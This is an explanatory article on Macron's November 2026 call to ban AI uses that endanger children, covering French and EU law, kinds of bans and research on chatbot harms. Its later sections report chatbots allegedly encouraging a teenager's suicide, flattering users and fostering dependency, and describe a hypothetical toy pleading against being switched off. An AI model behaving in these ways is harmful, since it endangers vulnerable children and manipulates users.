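# Macron's November 2026 call to ban AI that threatens children

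## Background: France, AI and children before November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the business daily Les Echos that if "certain uses of AI" (artificial intelligence) put children at risk, "it must be banned", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children* translated his words. The interview was one of several French announcements on AI in two days, some about children and others about the most powerful AI systems in general.

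- 9 November: Macron chairs a videoconference on the risks of advanced AI with about 50 political leaders, officials, company heads and researchers. They came from only eight countries' governments, plus companies and other bodies, according to the agency report in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so most of the 50 were not heads of government.
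- 9 November, evening: Les Echos puts the interview online. The president's office issues a declaration on the most capable AI models, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- 10 November: a commission of nine experts delivers a report on generative AI and vulnerable users, "Protéger sans empêcher" ("Protect without preventing"), which the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) introduces.
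- 10 November, evening: the president's office publishes a set of voluntary commitments on AI and children, the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). The Paris Peace Forum, an annual international conference, opens the same day.

### The technology, and three ways to restrict it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A company builds it by training a model, a very large mathematical function, on huge collections of existing material until it can plausibly continue a text or complete a picture. A text model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the preceding text, including what the user typed. Nobody writes or approves the answers beforehand. Unlike a publisher, who can read an entire children's book before selling it, the maker of a text model can only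 sample the answers it tends to give, and those answers may drift over a long conversation. Testing is therefore prominent in the French proposals, although it can never cover everything a child might see.

A chatbot is a generative AI program that a person converses with, such as ChatGPT. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. The two overlap in practice, since a teenager can also confide in a chatbot sold for homework or office work. The French experts looked at both, and at toys with AI built in. One worry about all of them is emotional dependency, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company and finding it hard to stop. The Élysée counted 33 million users of generative AI in France at the start of 2026, nearly half the population.

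The videoconference of 9 November was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and about dangers to collective security that have little to do with childhood. Frontier models still have a bearing on child protection, because the same few companies build them and run the best-known chatbots. But a company can run an AI companion or a talking toy on a smaller, older model that no rule for frontier models would cover, and the same model can power both a maths tutor and a simulated girlfriend. A government that wants to protect children therefore has to decide whether its rule applies to the model or to the product the child uses.

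It also has to decide what kind of rule it wants, because "ban" can mean very different things. A use ban forbids a particular product, design feature or use of AI, for everyone or for a group. An age ban shuts everyone below a certain age out of a service, however good or bad the service is. Macron's plan to keep under-15s off certain social networks is an example. Prior authorisation keeps a product off the market until someone has tested and approved it, as with medicines, which moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the seller. In the Les Echos interview, Macron spoke of banning uses and also of "pre-certification", a form of prior authorisation.

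### From the "Wild West" to the G7

Macron compared AI to the Wild West well before he connected it with children. In February 2025, days before France hosted an international AI summit in Paris, he told several French regional newspapers that "AI can't be the Wild West". Japan Today's *Macron says AI should not be 'Wild West'* (2025), an AFP report, lists discrimination and mass control of society as the harms he had in mind, but not harm to children. He was at least as worried that Europe would set itself too many rules, part ways with other countries and lose the ability to innovate. His answer at the time was a declaration that any country could sign "on a completely voluntary basis", with principles on rights, the environment, reliable news and intellectual property.

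Alongside the same summit, the Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments, companies and campaigners together, formed a coalition called iRAISE with the organisation everyone.AI. Its founding text, *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*, contains an early version of the argument Macron later made himself. According to the text, generative AI can mimic human relationships, so children, who are immature and whose brains are still developing, may form unhealthy attachments to a program and end up with weaker social skills. The text gives equal weight to the risk that children without access to AI will fall behind.

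OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined iRAISE, as did nine governments, including those of France, Denmark, Norway, Chile and Senegal. The members set out to write shared guidelines, assess the benefits and risks of products that children use, and encourage long-term studies of child development. They also wanted AI to suit a child's age "by design", which means that companies would build different products for young children and older teenagers. None of these objectives is a ban, which is perhaps unsurprising given that the coalition includes the main chatbot companies. The preference for research and voluntary commitments carried over into the French proposals of 2026.

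In an October 2025 *Q&A* with Context, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, who had led the preparations for the Paris summit, argued for acting early. She said people had first thought social media "quite innocuous" and had recognised the harm to children's self-image and self-esteem only once the platforms were enormous. AI was still in its infancy, she argued, but children were already using it heavily, so it was time to act. Her case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on how closely chatbots resemble social networks, and does not by itself show that chatbots do harm.

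Bouverot also named the main practical difficulty, which is that the companies are global, so rules in one country are not enough. France was due to take the chair of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and planned to put children and AI on the agenda. The chair rotates every year, and the country that holds it sets the programme but gains no legal power, because the G7 cannot pass laws and its declarations are not binding.

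On 19 February 2026 in New Delhi, Macron announced that one priority of the G7 presidency would be "children's protection against AI and digital-related abuse". India was hosting the next summit in the series, a year after co-chairing the Paris summit with France, according to *New Delhi summit calls for AI in the public interest*, from the French development agency AFD. Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) reports that he justified the priority by arguing that children should not encounter online what the law forbids in the real world.

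The principle fits some harms much better than others. GMX's *Emmanuel Macron pushes back against US criticism of Europe’s approach* reported that Macron was speaking amid mounting concern over AI tools that generate sexualised images of children. The offline rule on such images is clear enough to apply to AI. The principle is harder to apply to a chatbot that keeps a lonely thirteen-year-old talking late into the night. No law forbids a person from being an absorbing friend, so a rule against emotional dependency needs some other basis, such as evidence of damage to health. In November Macron would base his case on risks to children's "mental health or their brain", a different test from the one he used in New Delhi.

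Macron also had a political reason to separate child protection from the rest of AI policy. At the Paris summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and the United States is the G7 member whose AI companies matter most. "Protecting children is not regulation, but civilisation", Macron said in New Delhi, as quoted in Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media*. He was trying to keep child protection out of the transatlantic dispute over regulation, and he asked India to join the countries that were restricting young people's access to social media. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, agreed that AI and online spaces should be safe for children, and India's technology minister said the government was discussing age limits for social media.

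The Paris Peace Forum did much of the groundwork between the summits. Its director of policy initiatives joined Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, in a Franco-Indian session on AI and children in New Delhi, according to the Forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The Forum then prepared an event in Paris for 15 June 2026 under the official label of the G7 presidency. Its *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the two main items on the programme as a manifesto by 95 young people from around the world and a scientific report on how generative AI affects development from birth to 17. The report was by Mathilde Cerioli, a neuroscientist, and Daniel Hipp, a specialist in cognitive and brain science. They urged the G7 countries to fit their AI policies to the different stages of childhood, which is more demanding than setting a single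 age limit.

The usage figures in their report help to explain the urgency:

| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| United States, ages 15–17 | One in two had used a generative AI app by 2025 |
| European Union, ages 16–24 | 63.8% had used generative AI by 2025 |
| United Kingdom, ages 13–18 | 66.5% were using it in 2025 |
| United States, ages 12–21 | 13.1% use it for mental health advice |

Among the British users, the share who turned to it every week rose from 31.1% to 45.6% in one year. The European figure, which the Forum summarised as nearly two in three "young Europeans", covers mostly adults, and the American figure on mental health also includes people over 18. Another finding, that nearly three in four American teenagers use generative AI for advice, emotional support or sensitive questions, covers everything from questions about acne to confessions of despair. The figures are good evidence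 that use among teenagers is common and growing fast, but they provide little evidence of how many children depend on a chatbot or how it affects them.

The Forum planned to continue the coalition's work at its next annual meeting, on 10 and 11 November, which partly explains why the French announcements fell so close together. The expert report had a separate origin. According to the Élysée, Macron had begun a reflection more than a year earlier on how digital technology affects democracies, and the report extended it to generative AI. In the meantime, the G7 had also discussed AI at Evian.

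### Who can make such a rule

Macron cannot enact such a ban himself. In France, the prime minister and members of parliament introduce bills, and parliament's two chambers, the National Assembly and the Senate, debate and vote on them. A president can propose an idea publicly, press the government to turn it into a bill, and sign the law once parliament passes it.

That route was difficult in the autumn of 2026 because the government had no majority in the National Assembly. Journal du Net's *Le gouvernement entame les débats sur le budget 2027 sans majorité* (2026) described the government's position as very fragile when the budget debate opened in October. On 4 November, five days before the interview, deputies had just rejected the revenue half of the budget, and every political group complained about the text, according to *"Indigeste", "sans cohérence", "contradictoire"*, a report by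 the parliamentary channel LCP.

A government facing a hostile Assembly can use Article 49.3 of the constitution to pass a bill without a vote, but the Assembly can then bring the government down with a motion of censure. LCP's *Budget 2027* reported that at the start of December the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was considering using the article for the budget and was negotiating with the Socialists and the far-right National Rally to survive a censure motion. Outside budget bills, a government may use the article for only one bill in each parliamentary session, so Lecornu would be unlikely to use it for a bill on chatbots.

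Macron's allies lacked a majority and had to find votes in other parties, but they might still be able to pass a child-protection bill. In January 2026 French lawmakers passed a bill to ban social media for under-15s, which then went to the Senate, according to B360 Nepal's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to shape rules with allies*.

The second limit on French action is the European Union, which already regulates much of this field. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend it and must agree on a common text. If the law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, and it already bans some uses of AI. B360 Nepal gives the example of systems that identify people in real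 time through cameras in public places. On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would govern minors' access to online services, including chatbots, but it has not yet become law.

France has a vote in the Council of the EU but cannot decide alone. Macron sits in the European Council, the meeting of national leaders that sets the EU's general direction but does not pass its laws. He therefore has to persuade the Commission, other governments and the European Parliament to back an EU-wide ban.

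Macron had six months left in office on the day of the interview. His second term ends on 14 May 2027, according to Xinhua's *French presidential election set for April 18, May 2 next year* (2026), and the constitution bars him from a third in a row. Voters were due to choose his successor on 18 April and 2 May. LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* considers it very likely that the new president will then dissolve the National Assembly, so a French bill still unfinished in the spring could face a different parliament as well as a different president. European laws tend to take longer than six months. The AI Act took about three years from the Commission's proposal to its adoption.

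## What Macron said in the Les Echos interview of 9 November 2026

Macron made the remarks in an interview with the newspaper *Les Echos*. A French-language account by the Swiss news agency ATS, La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), appeared at 10 p.m. on 9 November. An interview has no legal force, and the agency accounts do not mention a bill or decree, but they include enough of his wording to show the scope of his call.

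In the interview's best-known sentence, as translated in Hürriyet Daily News, Macron said that "if there is a risk for children with certain uses of AI", then "it must be banned". He added that AI should not be "the Wild West" just because it is AI, a comparison he had also made in February 2025.

La Télé also includes a sentence missing from the English account, in which Macron said the present system is not tenable and has to change, "jusqu'à l'interdire s'il est mauvais" (up to banning it if it is bad). This makes his position milder, because a ban is the last resort. It also sets a different condition, since a product can carry some risk to children without being bad on the whole. He may have used "system" to mean an individual AI system, such as a chatbot, or the whole arrangement under which companies offer AI to children without anyone checking it first.

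In English accounts, Macron wanted a ban where AI "threatened" children's "mental health or their brain". The French accounts, including Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), quote the word "risque" (risk) and then "santé mentale, leur cerveau" (mental health, their brain), with no "or". "Risk" is therefore probably closer to what he said than "threat", which most people would take as more serious.

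Both halves of this test would need work before a court could apply it. Doctors can diagnose depression or an eating disorder, and researchers can study whether a product makes them more common. A risk to the brain is harder to define because everything a child learns changes the brain. A law would have to specify a measurable loss, perhaps in sleep, attention or language. The test would also miss some dangers if used alone. A toy that sends a child's bedroom conversations to advertisers, or a chatbot that explains how to light a barbecue with petrol, can harm a child without affecting mental health.

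### "Certain uses" and "wherever"

Several headlines were broader than the quotation. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) and the almost identical headline in Hürriyet Daily News both leave out "certain uses". The headline of *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026), on the French technology site Clubic, omits the phrase too and uses "partout" (everywhere), although the summary underneath quotes "certains usages" correctly. The Clubic headline also mentions chatbots and connected toys, which the quoted sentence does not.

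Other editors wrote more careful headlines. The French version of the Euronews story, *Macron veut interdire l’IA lorsqu’elle menace la santé mentale des enfants* (2026), limits the ban to threats to children's mental health. EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) keeps the word "uses". La Télé's headline instead suggests that Macron wants to forbid children to use AI, since it refers to banning AI "aux enfants".

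Macron more plausibly meant a ban on certain uses of AI than on AI itself, though his grammar gives the broader headlines some basis. He said "il faut l'interdire", and the singular pronoun strictly refers to AI, since "certains usages" is plural. But people often use the pronoun loosely in spoken French for whatever they have just been talking about, and it would be odd to single out certain uses and then call for a ban on the whole technology.

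The two differ greatly in practice. Suppose a school gives thirty pupils a chatbot for practising English vocabulary, and one of them starts confiding in it every night. If the law forbids certain uses, the supplier has to stop the chatbot from acting as a confidant, and the other pupils keep their vocabulary practice. If the law forbids AI wherever it threatens a child, the school probably has to withdraw the chatbot because it threatens one pupil.

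"Wherever" would also cover AI that children never talk to, such as the software that picks their next video or marks their exams. A rule about certain uses can cover those too, but lawmakers must list and justify each one. Such a rule therefore takes longer to write but is much easier for a company to follow.

Neither version makes clear whether the ban would cover only AI that children use, or also AI that adults use in ways that endanger children. For example, an adult who uses an image generator to make sexualised pictures of a real child puts that child at risk, even if the child never uses the program. Macron's sentence is broad enough to include this, but his other remarks, about checking models before they reach "children's hands", suggest that he was mainly thinking of children as users.

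### Three dangers in one framework

Macron said he did not want to refuse these innovations but wanted "a framework that takes into account the dangers", which he sorted into three categories: "our children, democratic security, and major national security issues". The accounts do not define the last two. Democratic security presumably includes the manipulation of elections and public debate, and national security presumably includes cyberattacks and help with making weapons.

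He called for a ban only in connection with children, and the same rule seems unlikely to work for all three categories. To protect children, a regulator needs to know how a product behaves in a long conversation with a nine-year-old. Preventing cyberattacks requires a separate test of what a frontier model can do for a skilled and hostile adult, because a model might pass either test and fail the other.

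Macron also changed his approach by grouping the dangers together. In New Delhi, he had kept child protection apart from the dispute with Washington over regulation. In November he put it in the same framework as national security and said that France and its partners were creating "the beginnings of frontier AI regulation". The change may help him, since it is easier to win support for rules that protect children than for most other rules on AI. But a government that dislikes the regulation of frontier models now has a reason to resist the whole package, including the protections for children.

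Macron promised to "advance European regulation" and to push "the Americans, the Canadians, and others to do as we do". The French verb in La Télé is "porter" (to carry or champion), which fits the limits of his office. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were on that day's videoconference, but the accounts do not report that either agreed to ban anything. The priorities Macron announced after the meeting were evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers.

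It was also unclear what the Americans and Canadians would be copying, since the charter on children was voluntary and the ban did not yet exist.

### One talking toy under three kinds of ban

The differences between a use ban, prior authorisation and an age ban are easier to see with an example, a hypothetical plush bear for six-year-olds that runs on a chatbot. A microphone picks up the child's question, and software turns it into text. The maker's server sends the text to a model with hidden instructions to act like a cheerful bear, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply. The bear tells stories and can say a lot about dinosaurs. It also stores the child's name, and when the child wants to switch it off, it says it will be lonely.

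| | Use ban on emotional pressure | Prior authorisation | Age ban for under-15s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the bear | It stays on sale if the maker removes the pleading | It stays out of the shops until it passes tests | Its intended users may not use it |
| Who has to prove something | The regulator, that the bear breaks the rule | The maker, that the bear is safe enough | The maker or seller, that the user is old enough |
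| When the check happens | Usually after sale | Before sale | At sale or first use |
| A bear that never pleads | Legal | Legal once approved | Still off limits |

A use ban is difficult to draft, although it looks the most precise. A rule against "emotional manipulation" would be so broad that lawyers could dispute its meaning for years. A rule against asking a child not to switch off the toy would be easy to test but also easy to get round, since the bear could sigh instead. Because the model generates each reply anew, no maker can guarantee that the bear will never plead, so a ban on particular words would sooner or later make nearly every such toy illegal. A workable rule would have to cover what the maker controls, namely the hidden instructions, the bear's memory and the testing before release.

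Lawmakers could also ban chatbots in toys for young children altogether. That would still be a use ban, because it forbids one use of the technology. Shops could no longer sell teddy bears with built-in chatbots, but a six-year-old could still use a homework chatbot on a parent's tablet.

Under prior authorisation, testers would talk to the bear for hours as a small child might, and an authority would then approve or reject it. The approval would apply to the bear they tested, but the maker can replace the model on its server overnight without anyone touching the toy. The rule would therefore have to say which updates need a fresh test. Retesting after every update would delay security fixes, but with no retesting, the certificate would soon be out of date.

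Macron said that companies would accept the principle of "pre-certification", with a prior review of "models". But the model inside the bear might behave well in a test and plead with children only because of the maker's hidden instructions, so the examiners would need to test the finished toy. According to EconoTimes, the French expert panel recommended checking consumer generative AI systems before they reach the market, which comes closer to testing the finished toy.

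An age ban avoids these arguments about behaviour because nobody needs to decide what counts as manipulation. Macron praised this quality in January 2026, when he described a rule keeping under-15s off social networks as "clear for our teenagers, clear for families, clear for teachers", according to Euronews' *Macron calls for ban on social media for under 15s* (2026). But under such a ban, the child loses the stories and the dinosaurs along with the pleading, and the maker has no reason to build a better bear for children. A lonely sixteen-year-old with an AI companion also gets no protection.

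Age bans also fit social networks better than toys. Euronews reported that social media companies had revoked access to about 4.7 million accounts identified as children's in Australia, where the limit is 16. A talking toy may have no account in the child's name. A parent buys it, sets it up and gives it to the child, so an age ban on talking toys would in practice ban selling them for children.

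"Certain uses" suggests a ban on particular uses, and "pre-certification" suggests prior authorisation, although Macron described pre-certification as something companies would accept, not something the law would require. The accounts mention an age limit only for social networks, which they treat as a separate campaign. Macron most likely wanted companies to have their models checked before children use them, and a ban only on uses that prove harmful and that nobody can fix, rather than on all AI for children.

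### How much risk is enough?

Taken literally, "if there is a risk" sets no minimum level of risk, so no chatbot could pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very good chatbot gives a child a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and French children have five million conversations with it a week. It would then give five dangerous answers a week. Any widely used chatbot will give some children dangerous answers at some point.

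A ban at that threshold would also remove useful products, such as AI maths tutors and programs that help children with speech impairments talk to classmates, because both can give wrong or upsetting answers. Banning the tutor would hurt a child with nobody at home to help with homework more than a child whose parents can explain fractions. Parents and governments accept this sort of trade-off for bicycles and swimming pools, which injure children every year.

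There is still a serious case for a low threshold. Young children cannot judge whether a friendly machine is good for them, and early damage may be hard to undo. Products also spread faster than researchers can study them. La Télé notes that the effects of AI on children have been studied less than those of social networks, so a generation may grow up before a government has firm proof. Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot had argued for acting early on similar grounds.

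The precautionary principle in France's constitutional Charter for the Environment is one example of how to act under this kind of uncertainty without banning everything. It applies when damage, though uncertain, could be serious and irreversible, and it calls for provisional and proportionate measures. The principle covers the environment, not chatbots, and Macron does not appear to have invoked it. But unlike his sentence, it sets a minimum level of harm and limits the response.

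The choice of threshold decides what happens to the bear and the maths tutor:

- If a plausible story about harm is enough, both have to go, since a child could become attached to a patient tutor as well.
- If regulators need studies showing harm to children who used the product, both stay on sale, possibly for years.
- If regulators weigh the harm against the benefit and ask whether the maker can remove the harmful part, the tutor very likely stays. The bear stays too if it can talk about dinosaurs without begging for company.

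Macron's remark about changing a system, and banning it if it is bad, fits the last of these best. It would be unfair to hold him to the literal meaning of "a risk" in an interview. But the word matters politically, because almost nobody would defend a use of AI that they agreed was harming children. The disagreement is about how much harm, to how many children, and on what evidence, and his sentence doesn't address those points.

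### Ages, authority and timing

Macron left the threshold open, and he is not reported to have named a product to ban or given an age limit for AI. "Children" might mean everyone under 18, as it usually does in international law, or only those under 15, as in his plan for social networks. The difference matters for AI companions, because an older teenager is much more likely than a six-year-old to look for a simulated girlfriend.

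He also did not say who would decide that a use had become too risky. Legislators could list forbidden uses, which would be predictable but soon out of date. They could let a regulator withdraw products, which would be quicker but would need a legal standard to stop the regulator from acting on a hunch. Companies could decide for themselves under the charter, but a company that voluntarily removes a profitable feature can bring it back.

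"European regulation" could have meant an amendment to the AI Act, a new law, or the proposed EU KIDS Act. The accounts do not mention the KIDS Act or give a date by which Macron expected a ban.

Macron had been far more definite about social networks. By the summer of 2026, that campaign had an age limit, a bill and a target date. Petrequin (2026) reported in *French President Macron backs effort to ban kids under 15* that French lawmakers had reached a compromise on 20 July that could let the ban take effect at the start of the new school year. For AI, Macron had so far offered a principle and a promise to press for European rules.

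## The evidence that chatbots harm children

Macron's call assumes that some uses of AI put children's mental health or brains at risk. Researchers have asked thousands of children how they use chatbots but have run far fewer experiments, and several of the best-known ones tested only adults. *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, describes the evidence on children as "still catching up to rapidly evolving products".

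### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Two American surveys give the most detail. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for safer technology for children, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12.

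| Purpose | McClain and colleagues: all teenagers, 13–17 | Common Sense Media: AI users, 9–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 54% | 85% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 89% |
| Conversation | 16%, casual conversations | 40%, practising conversations or social skills |
| Feelings | 12%, emotional support or advice | 37%, discussing feelings or personal problems |

The gap in the last row is large, partly because Common Sense gave its figure as a share of only the children who use AI. Its 37% is about 32% of all the children it surveyed. Its question was also broader. A girl who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend has discussed a personal problem, but she might not call the answer emotional support. Between an eighth and a third of American children have probably taken personal matters to AI, and neither figure shows how often they do it.

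Estimates for AI companions vary even more. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 study by Common Sense in which 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion and over half used one regularly. That seems inconsistent with the 16% who told Pew they had casual conversations with chatbots. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference, since a teenager who swaps jokes with a fictional character might count that as using a companion but not as having a conversation.

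### Loneliness and dependency

Common Sense asked children who use AI how hard it would be to stop for a month. One in five said it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. The question does not distinguish children who would miss a confidant from those who would miss help with essays. Some of the reliance is about homework, since 16% of those who use AI for homework said they had trouble starting or finishing it without AI.

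A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 9% of the children who use AI, sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. This is a better sign of emotional dependency but an imperfect one, since a child can feel understood by a chatbot and still give it up easily.

In the same survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that heavy use may displace healthier ways of coping. Age could also account for part of the gap, because older children use AI more and may be lonelier anyway. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions each child only once.

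An experiment can show whether chatbots cause harm if the researchers decide at random who uses what. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, randomly assigning them to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, some personal and some not. These assignments made fairly little difference overall. The people who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial, like the survey, can't show that heavy use was the cause. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it. The trial included no children.

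Dependency is also hard to test for, because it may build up through exchanges that all look harmless. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. A tester who read any one of these messages would probably pass it. Over months, such messages might draw the child away from other people, or comfort a child who has few people to turn to. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently, so even a good study of older teenagers would not show how it affects younger children.

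### Learning and the developing brain

In an experiment on learning by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths in class under three conditions. One group had only books and notes, another could also use an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and the third had a version that gave hints but not answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the hint version scored 127% higher.

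Then all the pupils sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, probably because they had copied answers instead of working them out. Those who had received hints did about as well as the book group. The trial covered one school, one subject and a few lessons, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But it shows that two chatbots built on the same model can affect children differently. An age ban would have removed both chatbots, while a use ban could have removed only the one that gave answers.

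The evidence that chatbots damage the brain is much thinner than the evidence that they worsen exam results. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 adults as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and they had more trouble quoting their own essays afterwards. A brain normally works less hard on an easier task, and a calculator might well have a similar effect on someone doing long division. People often cite the study as a sign that AI harms the brain, but it could not show lasting damage, and nobody in it was under 18.

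Cerioli and Hipp's report for the Paris Peace Forum's coalition, *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*, first appeared at a webinar on 21 May 2026. The webinar was organised with the research group behind Children and Screens' *Shaping GenAI's Impact on Child Development* (2026). The report maps effects on thinking, emotions and relationships, but its subtitle, as the Paris Peace Forum gives it, refers to an "emerging scientific consensus on anticipated benefits and risks". "Anticipated" suggests that much of the report concerns effects that researchers expect. Such expectations can be sound even if nobody has measured the effects yet.

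According to Children and Screens' *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*, dozens of experts endorsed the report, including Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics. Their support is good evidence that specialists take the risks seriously, but weaker evidence that children have already been harmed.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reviewed dozens of studies and were similarly tentative. They concluded that a chatbot could help a young child's language development but could also distort the child's idea of how people behave with each other, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is reshaping childhood* (2026). If both are true of the same product, anyone applying a test based on "the brain" would have to weigh better language against poorer social understanding.

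### Self-harm and the court cases

The most serious accusation is that chatbots have encouraged children to kill themselves. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. None directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they handled questions of intermediate risk inconsistently. The researchers asked one question at a time, which is easier for a chatbot than a long conversation with a distressed teenager. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

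The lawsuits centre on long conversations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), and Nolan reports that he had engaged in sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders.

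Character Technologies replied that the chatbot's words were speech, which the American constitution protects. It argued that courts had dismissed earlier suits over music, films and video games for this reason (quoted in George Mason University slides on chatbot liability, 2026). It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. The judge still let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

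In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days, until April, to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms. The companies did not admit liability, so the cases did not establish whether a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

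*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) claims that the product had a defective design and that the company failed to warn of the danger.

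OpenAI denied responsibility. In its answer to the court, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, it blamed any harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also argued that he had a history of mental illness and had ignored repeated suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats.

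The argument about misuse may help OpenAI in court, but it is a weak reason for a government to leave chatbots alone, because distressed teenagers will predictably ask about self-harm whatever the terms of use forbid. The argument about earlier illness is stronger, because illness can lead to suicide without any chatbot. But a chatbot could also make an existing illness worse, and a child who is already ill needs more protection than most.

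In February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case to 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it blame features that they say create dependency, including ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. Most of the people in these cases were adults. Of the eight cases in the original request, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

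The number of cases was still growing in October 2026. One new suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI cannot use the defense it used against the Raines. So far, however, only the family's account is public.

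Eight American states also sued OpenAI that month, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This charge is probably easier to prove than the cause of a particular death, since the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew.

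These cases cannot show how often chatbots harm children. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Among so many users, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. It might also have talked other users out of suicide, and those conversations do not lead to lawsuits. But the transcripts can show that a product failed badly with a particular child. A government does not need to know chatbots' effect on the average child before it requires them to stop giving suicide instructions.

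### Sexual images

AI-made sexual images harm children much more directly. Someone takes an ordinary photograph of a child, perhaps from a school website or a social network, and uses an image generator to produce a naked or sexual version. Classmates may pass the picture around, or a stranger may threaten to publish it unless the child sends money or real images. Making the image is itself abuse, so there is no need to establish whether the child was already lonely.

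UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed children in 11 countries. In February 2026, UNICEF announced their estimate that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had had images of themselves turned into sexually explicit fakes in the past year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25.

The estimate relies on children's own reports. The true number may be higher, because many victims never find out that an image exists and others are ashamed to mention it. Some children may also blame AI for a picture that someone edited by hand, which would inflate the estimate. France was not among the 11 countries, so the figures may not apply to French children.

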